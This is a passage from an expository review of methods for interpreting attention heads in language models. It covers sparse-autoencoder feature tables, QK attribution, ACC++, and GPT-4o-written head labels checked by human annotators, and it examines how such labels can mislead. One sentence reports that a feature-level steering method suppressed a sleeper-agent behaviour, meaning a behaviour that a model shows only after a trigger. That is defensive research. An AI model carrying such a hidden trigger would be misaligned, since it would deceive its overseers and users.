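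*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measures how closely features match tokens at different depths. Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which detects the feature in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds the stream. Liu and Deng tested whether the encoder vector lines up with a coherent group of input tokens and whether the decoder vector promotes a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, input matches are very common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model, while output matches become common only later. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features pass each test. The percentages depend on thresholds they chose by inspection, but the pattern held when they varied the thresholds. Token pairs therefore probably miss most of what heads in the middle layers read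 and write.

### Building a feature table for Gemma 2 2B

The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* describes how to build a feature table without running the model. It covers layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and uses autoencoders with 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models.

Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the layer 12 autoencoder. An active feature contributes this vector to the stream that layer 13 reads. The author multiplies it, coordinate by coordinate, by the learned coefficients $\mathbf{g}$ of the norm that precedes the attention layer, and then by the head's query, key and value weights:

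$$\mathbf{q}_i = (\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{d}_i)\,W_Q \qquad \mathbf{k}_j = (\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{d}_j)\,W_K \qquad \mathbf{v}_j = (\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{d}_j)\,W_V$$

On the output side, the author works backwards from the layer 13 autoencoder. Each encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ goes through the coefficients $\mathbf{g}'$ of the norm on the attention layer's output, and then through the transposed output weights:

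$$\mathbf{p}_t = (\mathbf{g}'\odot\mathbf{e}_t)\,W_O^{T}$$

The result is the direction in the head's inner space that activates feature $t$ most strongly. Two sets of dot products then give the tables:

$$\mathrm{QK}_{ij} = \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{OV}_{jt} = \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{p}_t$$

The OV table is the matrix $M$ from the previous section with decoder vectors in place of $E$ and encoder vectors in place of $U$. Each table has 268 million entries per head. The author ranks the entries by absolute value and attaches a description to each feature.

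The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts autoencoder features. The post credits them to GPT-4o, but Neuronpedia's page for a feature in layer 6 of the same series lists the smaller GPT-4o mini. The model that wrote the descriptions may therefore have been weaker than the post implies.

### Readable rows and baffling ones

The rows below come from the OV table for head 0, with the descriptions slightly shortened.

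| Source feature (layer 12) | Target feature (layer 13) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the word "little" | mathematical equations and physical variables | 0.63 |
| the word "little" | prepositions and their relationships | −0.63 |
| mathematical notation | different types of hats and roofs | 0.38 |
| constants in mathematical expressions | social equity and representation | −0.35 |
| scientific research and studies | past participles and auxiliary verbs for completed actions | 0.29 |

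The author likes the last row and attributes it to scientists nearly always writing in the perfect tense. Another explanation is that they often write in the passive, which also combines an auxiliary with a past participle, as in "was measured". The row is readable, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The author says the rows for "little", which have the highest scores in the list, are puzzling. The "hats and roofs" row looks just as strange, but its description may be wrong. Mathematicians call the circumflex over a symbol a hat, and a feature for the circumflex would be a sensible target for mathematical notation. Checking this guess would require reading the passages that activate the feature.

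For the "social equity" row, the author suggests that the head rules out the social meaning of "equality" when the text is mathematical. But the same source feature also promotes "mathematical or logical expressions" with a score of 0.36, and two other source features in the list promote that target and suppress social equity by almost equal amounts. The two targets may simply have nearly opposite vectors $\mathbf{p}_t$, in which case promoting one suppresses the other. The suppression also has no effect unless the social equity feature would otherwise have been active, since a feature's activation can't go below zero.

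Head 7 has more of these mirrored rows. Its twelve strongest OV entries involve only six source features and six target features, in three groups of four. In one group, the word "already" raises scientific measurements (0.97) and lowers organizations (−0.87), while punctuation marks lower scientific measurements (−0.97) and raise organizations (0.91). Each group looks like a single contrast listed four times. The author calls another group, which includes healthcare job postings and references to boys, totally nonsensical. Merging each group into one entry would show how few independent findings are at the top of the list.

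### What the procedure leaves out

The post's procedure ignores the MLP in layer 13, which changes the residual stream between the head's output and the point where the autoencoder reads it. A head could therefore promote a feature that the MLP then cancels. Gemma Scope also includes autoencoders for the attention output, which would avoid this problem, but Neuronpedia had no downloadable descriptions for them at the time. Friedman and colleagues avoid the problem by decomposing a head's output directly into features.

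The author also leaves out rotary position encoding, which may affect head 0 more than anything in its QK table does. As a rough check, the author took the layer 12 autoencoder's decoder bias as an average residual vector and computed how its query-key score changes with distance. The result suggests that head 0 attends mostly to the previous token. The head's largest QK entry is only 0.10, compared with 0.33 for head 7, so the feature pairs may have little influence on where it attends.

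Other problems come from the features. The author found that many descriptions were poor; for example, features supposedly about product descriptions kept activating on unrelated text. One feature, described as "numerical patterns or symbols related to lists or sequences", is the query feature in 14 of the 31 strongest QK rows for head 0. Some features also recur across heads, which the author attributes to the norm coefficients amplifying them. A simple test of this explanation would be to divide each score by the length of $\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{d}_i$.

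In head 7's QK list, 15 of the 31 rows pair a feature with itself. The author finds this intuitive, since a head might attend to earlier text on the same subject, but these rows take up space that less obvious pairs could fill. The post therefore includes a second list that omits self-pairs and keeps only positive scores. Its highest score is 0.21, down from 0.33 in the first list. Removing self-pairs is reasonable, but removing negative scores is harder to justify because only differences between scores matter in a QK table. Liu and Deng found that the aggregate QK scores in Llama-3.1 8B are almost uniformly negative in every layer.

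### How errors compound

The names in a token table are exact, so only the connection can be wrong. A feature row is right only if the source description, the target description and the connection are all right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of descriptions are accurate, that 80% of the connections are real, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a given row is right is then

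$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

If only 60% of the descriptions are accurate, it falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.29$.

Errors in a real table aren't independent. If the description of the "numerical patterns" feature is wrong, so are 14 of head 0's 31 strongest QK rows. Readers also can't tell from a strange row which of its parts failed, and a sensible row can be a coincidence, since the list comes from 268 million candidates.

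Even when both descriptions are accurate, they may not show what the features do. Liu and Deng point out that the usual descriptions summarize the contexts in which a feature is active, which doesn't establish how it affects the model's later computation. A feature for past participles may be active *on* a participle without making the model predict one, so the row "scientific research → past participles" doesn't justify the label "promotes past participles after mentions of research". In their "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues distinguish "Sally" features from "say Sally" features, which raise the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

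### Testing the weight-only scores

The post doesn't test its tables on running text. Liu and Deng provide such a test for the QK side, using the same construction in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They divide each score by the square root of the head's inner dimension and apply a softmax to each row, as if every feature were a position competing for attention. They call a query feature a query specialist if its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of this simulated attention in some head, and they call a feature a key hub if it receives more than 25% on average from its ten strongest queries.

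For each flagged feature, they then ran the model on the passage that activates it most, removed the feature, and measured how much the flagged head's attention changed. As a control, they removed a non-specialist feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of matching length. They repeated this in 35 sweeps of up to 100 pairs each.

| Flagged feature | Pairs in which it had the larger effect | Median ratio to the control's effect |
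|---|---|---|
| Query specialist | 93–100% | 43 to 2,161 |
| Key hub | 88–98% | 9 to 37 |

This is strong evidence that the weights can identify features that affect where a head attends. It is weaker evidence for individual rows, because the test doesn't check whether a particular query feature attends to a particular key feature, or whether either feature's description fits. The test also uses the passage most favourable to each feature. Results from one layer may not carry over to the next. In both Gemma 2 models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, in step with the models' alternation between local and full attention.

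### Attributing one attention score to feature pairs

A different approach is to explain a score that the model actually computed. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. They write the residual-stream vector at each position as a sum of active features, plus the autoencoder's bias $\mathbf{b}$ and an error $\mathbf{r}$ for whatever it failed to reconstruct:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{r}$$

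Here $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. The score is linear in the query-side vector and in the key-side vector, so it expands into a sum over pairs:

$$\mathbf{x}_q W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k^{T} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{T}\big) + \text{terms with } \mathbf{b} \text{ and } \mathbf{r}$$

The expression in brackets is an entry in the weight-only QK table, apart from the treatment of the norm. How much an entry contributes to the score depends on the activations of the two features. An entry of 0.3 contributes 15 if the activations are 10 and 5, while an entry of 0.9 contributes nothing if either feature is inactive.

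Very few of the table's entries contribute to any one attention score. The layer 6 autoencoder on Neuronpedia averages about 70 active features per position. If layer 12 is similar, a single attention score involves about 70 × 70 = 4,900 feature pairs, or one in 55,000 of the table's entries. A weight-only table covers every text the model could read, but it includes pairs of features that never occur together. Attribution leaves these pairs out, though it covers only the prompts someone examined.

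Kamath and colleagues used the method to examine why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. The heads that carry the name forward attend to "Sally" partly because it's a name and partly because it's the name of an aunt. To test this, they scaled down the key-side aunt-or-uncle feature only in those heads' QK circuits. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

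In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", two separate interactions direct the attention. A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other. The cross terms are weak, so a single label for what the head attends to would merge two conditions that contribute independently. Query-side bias also interacts with name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query features are. A table with only feature pairs would omit this bias interaction.

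The QK side can add a lot to an OV table, as another example shows. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one set of heads that attend when the colour fits the object and another set that attend when it doesn't. Yellow–banana pairs raise the attention score in the first set and lower it in the second, and red–banana pairs do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues replaced the "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side, the answer changed from Yes to No. The explanation depended on which heads attended, because the features on "banana" didn't make clear why the answers differed.

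For the output side, they compute a head loading, which measures how much of the connection between two features goes through a given head:

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(\mathbf{d}_s W_{VO}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{T}\big)\,A_{ts}$$

$A_{ts}$ is the attention from the target feature's position to the source feature's position. This formula uses the target's decoder vector, while the LessWrong post uses the target's encoder vector, so the two methods could rank the same connections differently.

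The method explains the score before the softmax, so it doesn't directly show why a head preferred one position to another. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. Error terms can also hide part of the mechanism. In a multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features for a correct answer, but error terms prevented the researchers from fully tracing how the model had computed those features. The researchers also label heads by their role on the prompt at hand and don't generally expect a head to have only that role on other text, so attribution is a good way to check a proposed label but a weak basis for a general one.

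*Feature-Resolved Attention*, by Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, also splits attention into contributions from features, and uses the result to steer models. It reports completely suppressing a sleeper-agent behaviour, which a model shows only after a trigger. This steering depends on what the features do, so its success doesn't show that the features' descriptions are accurate.

### ACC++ and signals from the head's own weights

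The methods above all need an autoencoder, and therefore inherit its errors. ACC++, a method from Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, gets its directions from the QK weights instead. A singular value decomposition writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of paired directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_m \sigma_m\,\mathbf{u}_m\mathbf{v}_m^{T}$$

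Each $\mathbf{u}_m$ is a direction on the query side, $\mathbf{v}_m$ is the key-side direction it interacts with, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the interaction. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs, compared with the 268 million feature pairs in the Gemma table.

When a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the vectors at the relevant positions into the contributions of earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings. It projects each contribution onto the singular directions, so each candidate signal is one component's output along one direction. It then estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight using integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. ACC++ removes the candidates with the largest contributions until the weight falls below a threshold, and labels the removed candidates as signals. Most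 signals use a single direction. The tracing needs only one forward pass and works with the weight after the softmax, so unlike QK attribution it accounts for competition between positions. It also includes rotary encoding.

The method works best if singular directions correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. In a toy model, attention broke down into a few singular directions only when at least one feature pair of interest was present. In Pythia, the breakdown generally became sparser during training. The Pythia evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the model's true features and the experiment used a single prompt.

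Singular directions don't come with descriptions, so Franco and colleagues generate them automatically. A query-side signal means little without the key-side vector it matches, so they first pair each signal $\mathbf{p}$ with the key-side unit vector $\mathbf{q}$ that maximizes $\mathbf{p}^{T}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{q}$. They then search 10,000 text sequences for token pairs with a high value of $(\mathbf{x}_d\cdot\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_s)$, where $\mathbf{x}_d$ is the vector at the query token and $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the vector at the source token. They give a language model the 40 highest-scoring passages, each 32 tokens long with both tokens marked, and have it write one short description.

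A different model then judges the description on 20 of those passages mixed with 20 random ones. It accepts a passage only if every marked token fits the description. Franco and colleagues call a signal interpretable if the judge accepts significantly more of the top passages than of the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested. They tested signals from 100 prompts, all of which require working out who receives an object, as in "Jack gave a basketball to".

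| Model | Signals | Interpretable | Median judge accuracy | Median share of top passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and earlier work on autoencoder features reported a median of 0.76. The results are respectable for directions that nobody trained to be interpretable, but the criterion for "interpretable" is easy to meet. For a signal with the median GPT-2 small values, the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top passages, and an accuracy of 0.70 means that it also accepts 9 of the 20 random ones. Fisher's exact test, which the study uses, gives a p-value of about 0.009, which would probably pass. A description can therefore count as interpretable while fitting almost half of random text. Franco and colleagues say that the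 criterion is meant to separate signal from noise and isn't a full measure of a description's quality.

In one of their examples, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name to complete "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of the match. When the recipient's name comes first in the sentence, the signals differ and their descriptions are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". The head's OV table is the same in both cases, so the label "copies names" would fit both and would not show the difference.

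The descriptions in this example come from Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that was too expensive to use on the full set of signals. The passages printed for the "second item" signal are mostly code and mathematical notation, such as a variable ending in 2 that follows one ending in 1. None contains a pair of people's names, so applying the description to "Jack and Kelly" is still an extrapolation, though a plausible one. The search also favours passages where a signal directly supports attending to a token. Franco and colleagues note that it may miss signals that work by suppressing competing tokens, and may bias the descriptions towards simple patterns of words and syntax.

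## Turning a table into a label

Labelling a table means reading its rows and stating what they have in common. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to do this for the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. A language model used this way is called an explainer model, and it adds its own errors to any already in the table.

### The naming step in MAPS

Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o each head's 30 salient source tokens, each with its five targets. They asked it to describe the inputs and the function behind the mappings, or to write "Unclear" if it saw no clear pattern. The prompt included two illustrations: "water", "ice" and "freeze" as inputs related to water, and "fire" → "f" as a mapping from a word to its first letter. GPT-4o returned its reasoning, one sentence on the input strings, and one on the pattern.

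GPT-4o received only the strings. Without the scores, it couldn't tell a strong mapping from a weak one, and it had no text showing the tokens in use.

GPT-4o also didn't always follow the instruction to write only "Unclear", and sometimes explained at length that the pattern was unclear. Elhelo and Geva therefore counted any reply containing the string "clear" as finding no pattern. This rule would also discard a real description containing the word "nuclear", and they treat the number of unlabelled heads as an upper bound. Some replies broke off partway, possibly because strings in the table looked like GPT-4o's own special tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated those queries with other random seeds.

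GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads, or about 1,380. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. As with other vocabulary projections, early heads are harder to interpret, so an early head without a label may still have a definite function.

### The human study

Five graduate students, all fluent in English, checked a random sample of 138 heads from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 xl. They answered up to three questions about each head:

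- Did GPT-4o correctly recognize whether the table had a pattern?
- How good was its description? (They answered this only if GPT-4o had described a pattern and they could see one too.)
- Was the pattern semantic, linguistic, general or "unnatural", meaning that it had no function they could recognize?

The instructions defined a recognizable pattern as one apparent in at least 20 of the 30 rows. Either the function had to be clear, as with words and their first letters, or the targets had to be closely related to each other. A pattern among the source tokens alone didn't count.

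GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present for 80% of the heads. In 87% of the errors, it described a pattern that the annotators couldn't see. When they could see a pattern, GPT-4o described one 95% of the time, and they rated under 2% of its descriptions "poor".

These percentages imply approximate counts. 20% of the 272 heads is about 54 errors. Of these, 87% is 47, and the other 7 are patterns that GPT-4o missed. If those 7 are 5% of the heads with a visible pattern, there were about 141 such heads, and GPT-4o labelled 134 of them.

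| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o described none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw a pattern | 134 | 7 | 141 |
| Annotators saw none | 47 | 84 | 131 |
| Total | 181 | 91 | 272 |

The annotators thus found no support for the labels of 47 heads, which is 17% of the sample and 26% of the 181 labels. By this reconstruction, GPT-4o labelled 67% of the sample, slightly more than the 62% reported for all heads. Rounding could explain the difference, because a detection rate between 94.5% and 95.5% would put the labelled share between 62% and 72%. If 17% of all 2,224 heads have an unsupported label, that is about 390 heads, or 28% of all labels, so with either labelled share it is reasonable to estimate that over a quarter of the labels are unsupported.

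The "poor" rating of under 2% covers only heads for which the annotators could see a pattern, so it leaves out the 47 unsupported labels. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o's "Unclear" for about 84 of 91 heads, making it more reliable than GPT-4o's labels.

The true rate of unsupported labels could be lower, because GPT-4o didn't have the 20-row rule and some of the 47 labels may describe a real pattern that covers only 12 or 15 rows. It could also be higher, because the annotators saw GPT-4o's description while judging the table, and a suggested pattern is easier to find. The rate probably also varies by depth, since Elhelo and Geva found more unnatural patterns and inaccurate descriptions in lower layers.

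The definition of a pattern is also rather loose. Head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B maps historical names mostly to years, and it would meet the second criterion even if the years were wrong, because the targets would still be years. Spelling variants count as separate rows, so a few words in several forms could make up most of the required 20.

Elhelo and Geva also classified 107 heads with identified patterns as semantic (38%), algorithmic (36%, such as capitalizing a word) or linguistic (26%, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition"). The breakdown has no category for unnatural patterns, so it presumably leaves them out.

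### Fitting the table and fitting the head

The annotators judged whether each label fit the same 150 token pairs that GPT-4o had used to write it. They didn't see where the head attends, what it writes on real text, or any of its other 50,000 or so rows, so a label they approved could still be wrong about the head.

Elhelo and Geva accurately describe the study as a test of plausibility. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), contrasts plausibility with faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match what the model does. According to the survey, explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Elhelo and Geva also tested MAPS on running text and by removing heads, but those experiments used the 20 relations they had defined in advance, so the results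 support the relation scores but don't directly support GPT-4o's labels.

Work on neurons, the individual units inside MLPs, suggests that the gap can be large. Feldhus and Kopf discuss a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 xl. A model then predicted each neuron's activity on a text from the description alone. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that descriptions written from a neuron's strongest examples can be poor guides to its general behaviour, but the result doesn't transfer directly to heads. Many neurons are polysemantic and may have no good short description, and errors by the model making the predictions could also have lowered the scores.

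### Too broad and too narrow

A label can also capture a real pattern but give it the wrong scope. A label that is too broad predicts pairs the head doesn't produce (low precision), and one that is too narrow misses pairs it does produce (low recall). The annotators' instructions treated scope separately from correctness. A description was correct if it had no wrong parts and inaccurate if it was too general or too specific, so it could be both correct and inaccurate.

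Head 16.1 of Pythia 6.9B is a good example. These are some of its rows:

| Source token | Some of its top targets |
|---|---|
| inhib | inhibition, inhibiting, inhibit |
| toler | tolerance, tolerate, tolerant |
| reluct | reluctance, resistance, resist |
| prophyl | protection, protective |
| surv | survival, protection |
| salvage | saving, save |
| destructive | destruction, destroying |

GPT-4o described the inputs as "truncated forms of words", often from contexts of "protection, resistance, or functionality". It wrote that the mappings mainly expand these forms into related words, often the full form of the input.

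The first part is too narrow, since "salvage" and "destructive" are whole words. "Expand" doesn't fit every fragment either, because for "prophyl" the head promotes "protection" rather than the obvious expansions, "prophylactic" or "prophylaxis". The second part is too broad, because "semantically related words" would cover almost any pair in the table and many outside it, and "functionality" adds very little.

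A better label might be "maps words about protecting, resisting or harming to words of similar meaning". It fits more of the rows, but it's still a guess. If the head completes fragments on any subject, it should also map "psych" to "psychology", and the new label would be too narrow. If it responds only to this theme, the truncated forms GPT-4o mentioned are in the table mostly because the vocabulary happens to contain them. The thirty rows don't show which is true, but the rows for a few fragments on other subjects would.

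Feldhus and Kopf note that explainer models often write summaries that are too broad or generic. They also warn that descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and the model, so two groups could publish different labels for the same table. It therefore makes sense to print the table next to the label and name the model that wrote the label.

### Catching unsupported labels

Elhelo and Geva suggest several remedies but leave them to future work. One is to query the explainer repeatedly and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign of low confidence. Another is to have a strong language model judge whether the description matches the mappings. They also mention classifiers that detect hallucination from a model's internal state, models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and simple similarity measures.

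Repeated queries should catch labels that GPT-4o invents more or less at random. They won't help if it makes the same mistake every time, for example because a few conspicuous rows suggest a theme that the others lack. A second judge seems better suited to catching the most common error, a description of a pattern that isn't there, but it has to be strict. In the ACC++ study, a judge with the median accuracy for GPT-2 small accepted nearly half of the random passages.

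Asking the judge for a verdict on every row, and then applying the 20-row rule, would make it stricter. The verdicts would also show which rows the label fails to explain, which is useful when a head has two functions. But all of these remedies check the label against the table, so a label that summarizes an unrepresentative table well would still pass.

### Descriptions based on inputs and on outputs

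Only two of the 16 studies in the survey's overview of description methods concern attention heads, so most of what researchers know about explainer models comes from work on neurons and autoencoder features.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual input-based method, which describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, with two output-based methods. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

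They then tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text with the feature turned up, and did the same with two other features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

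The study covered about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10%. The input test is easy to pass because any difference in the right direction counts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single score because it was consistent across models.

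They also compared input-based and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. One feature is active mainly on text about competition in business and promotes words about war. Both descriptions are correct, and together they suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither does alone.

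An OV table lists source tokens on the left and target tokens on the right, but the source tokens don't show what the head attends to, so an input-based label would have to start from text. The second study of heads in the survey, by Neo and colleagues (2024), took roughly this approach. They began with a neuron that predicts a particular token, found prompts that activate it strongly, identified the heads responsible, and had GPT-4 explain those heads. A label written that way could differ from a MAPS label for the same head without either being wrong.

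Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output-based methods to look for inputs that activate "dead" features, which had never been active in the data used to describe them. They tried sentences written from the descriptions and sequences built directly from the listed tokens. These inputs activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9% of the dead MLP features. Of the features they revived, 73% responded to a prompt with just a start marker and one listed token, and 12% responded to a written sentence. The comparison is uneven, because each feature was tested with 1,450 token sequences and only 150 sentences. Even so, the result is a reason to keep the original tokens when testing a label, since a prose description may lose the detail that matters.

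### Labels without an explainer model

It's also possible to skip the explainer. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, present a method called WeightLens that builds descriptions from weights. It works on the features of transcoders, which are sparse approximations of a model's MLP layers, and has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keep the tokens with exceptionally high scores. The cut-off is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the two other models. The decoder vector and the unembedding matrix give a list of promoted tokens in the same way.
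2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list of candidate inputs.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token and keep only those that activate the feature.

A standard language tool then merges forms of the same word, leaving a list of tokens rather than a sentence. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried adding the promoted tokens and using GPT-4o mini as an explainer to turn everything into one line, but the scores were comparable, so they consider the explainer optional. The promoted tokens are also optional, because they can't be validated in the third step.

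WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context.

The researchers compared the methods on about 250 features per layer. WeightLens matched or beat descriptions drawn from activating passages on two measures: whether a model could use the description to write text that activates the feature, and whether such text activates it more than random text does. It did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on text that fits the description. The listed tokens do activate the feature, but so do other things. This is a form of the "too narrow" problem, which validating the listed tokens can't fix. The evaluation also used a language model as judge, so the scoring still depends on a language model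 even though the labelling doesn't.

WeightLens doesn't apply to attention heads as it stands, but two of its ideas could. The first is to keep only unusually high scores. MAPS always takes 30 source tokens, so GPT-4o always has a full table in which to find a pattern, even if the head treats all tokens much alike. With a cut-off, such a head would have few rows or none. The second is to test each row by putting its source token into a text, and to drop the row if the head's output doesn't promote the listed targets. This would take some computation, but the explainer would then be labelling a pattern in the head's actual output.

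## How a table can mislead

A label can fit every row of its table and still be wrong about the head. For example, the choice of rows may be misleading, or the head may perform a function that no token pair can express.

### Choosing rows and heads after looking

GPT-2 xl has 50,257 tokens, so each 150-entry table in Elhelo and Geva shows about 6 in every 100 million entries of $M$. These entries are chosen for their extreme scores, so they don't represent $M$ as a random sample could. Every row of $M$ has five highest-scoring targets, even if the head's weights are noise. If the scores in a row were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 50,257 would typically be more than 4 standard deviations above the average. A target that stands out from its row is therefore weak evidence on its own.

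Noise would pick unrelated words, so it doesn't explain why so many tables look orderly. Part of the order comes from the embeddings. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, and if $\mathbf{e}_{s'} \approx \mathbf{e}_s$, then for almost any head

$$\mathbf{m}_{s'} = \mathbf{e}_{s'}W_{VO}U \approx \mathbf{e}_s W_{VO}U = \mathbf{m}_s$$

The same applies to targets with similar columns in $U$. If "week" maps to "month", "weeks" will probably map to "months", so the second row adds little evidence to the first. Similar tokens also have similar saliency ratios, so they tend to enter the table together, and thirty rows may contain only a handful of independent observations.

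Choosing among heads makes the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one head in twenty produces a striking table by accident. About 19 of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, from which Dar and colleagues picked their examples, would then do so. Running the procedure on every head, as Elhelo and Geva did, removes this choice, but researchers can still choose the rows and think of a description after seeing them.

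If a label stops fitting when different tokens are selected, that is a sign of a selection effect. For example, if the 30 most salient tokens suggest "time periods" and the next 30 don't, the label describes one group of similar words rather than the whole head.

### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case of this problem with neurons. The researchers ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business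 card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

To see how general this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each of 87 sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
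|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Random directions in the model's internal space produced patterns about as often as neurons did. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so people find patterns in short lists quite easily. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

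Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators and partly to the geometry of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The top ten sentences for any direction therefore tend to be near each other and share a subject, even if the direction as a whole doesn't represent that subject. Outliers also recur, with the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences taking up 48% of all top-ten places and one question about a rap lyric appearing in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

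For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs tested, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, which is far more pairs than chance would produce. So the neurons weren't meaningless, but their top examples were a poor way to find such relationships.

This study doesn't give an error rate for attention heads, but a table made from text can have the same problem. Elhelo and Geva cite the study as one reason to work from weights, which removes the dependence on a corpus. But thirty salient tokens can still all come from one region of the vocabulary, just as ten sentences can all come from one part of Quora. By analogy with the outliers, source tokens that appear in the tables of many unrelated heads deserve suspicion.

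### A mapping without the attention to use it

An OV table describes what a head writes if it attends to a token, and that condition matters a lot for head 8.11 of GPT-2 small. The head's static score for name copying is 0.88, which means that for about 116 of the 132 names in the dataset, the highest-scoring target is the name itself. Elhelo and Geva also computed dynamic scores by running the model and checking whether the head's output promoted the name most. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the score was 0.23, or about 30 names. When the prompt gave two examples of a name followed by an arrow and the same name, then a new name and an arrow, the score was 0.92.

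Elhelo and Geva attribute the difference to how much attention the name receives. To support this, they took the name-copying heads that an earlier study of the model had not identified and restricted those heads' attention to the name. The static and dynamic scores then had a correlation of 0.94. But the two prompts also end differently. The first ends with the name, so the head has to attend from the name to itself, while the second ends with an arrow after the name. The comparison therefore can't show whether the examples or the position of the query token made the difference. Either way, the OV weights don't predict when the head copies names.

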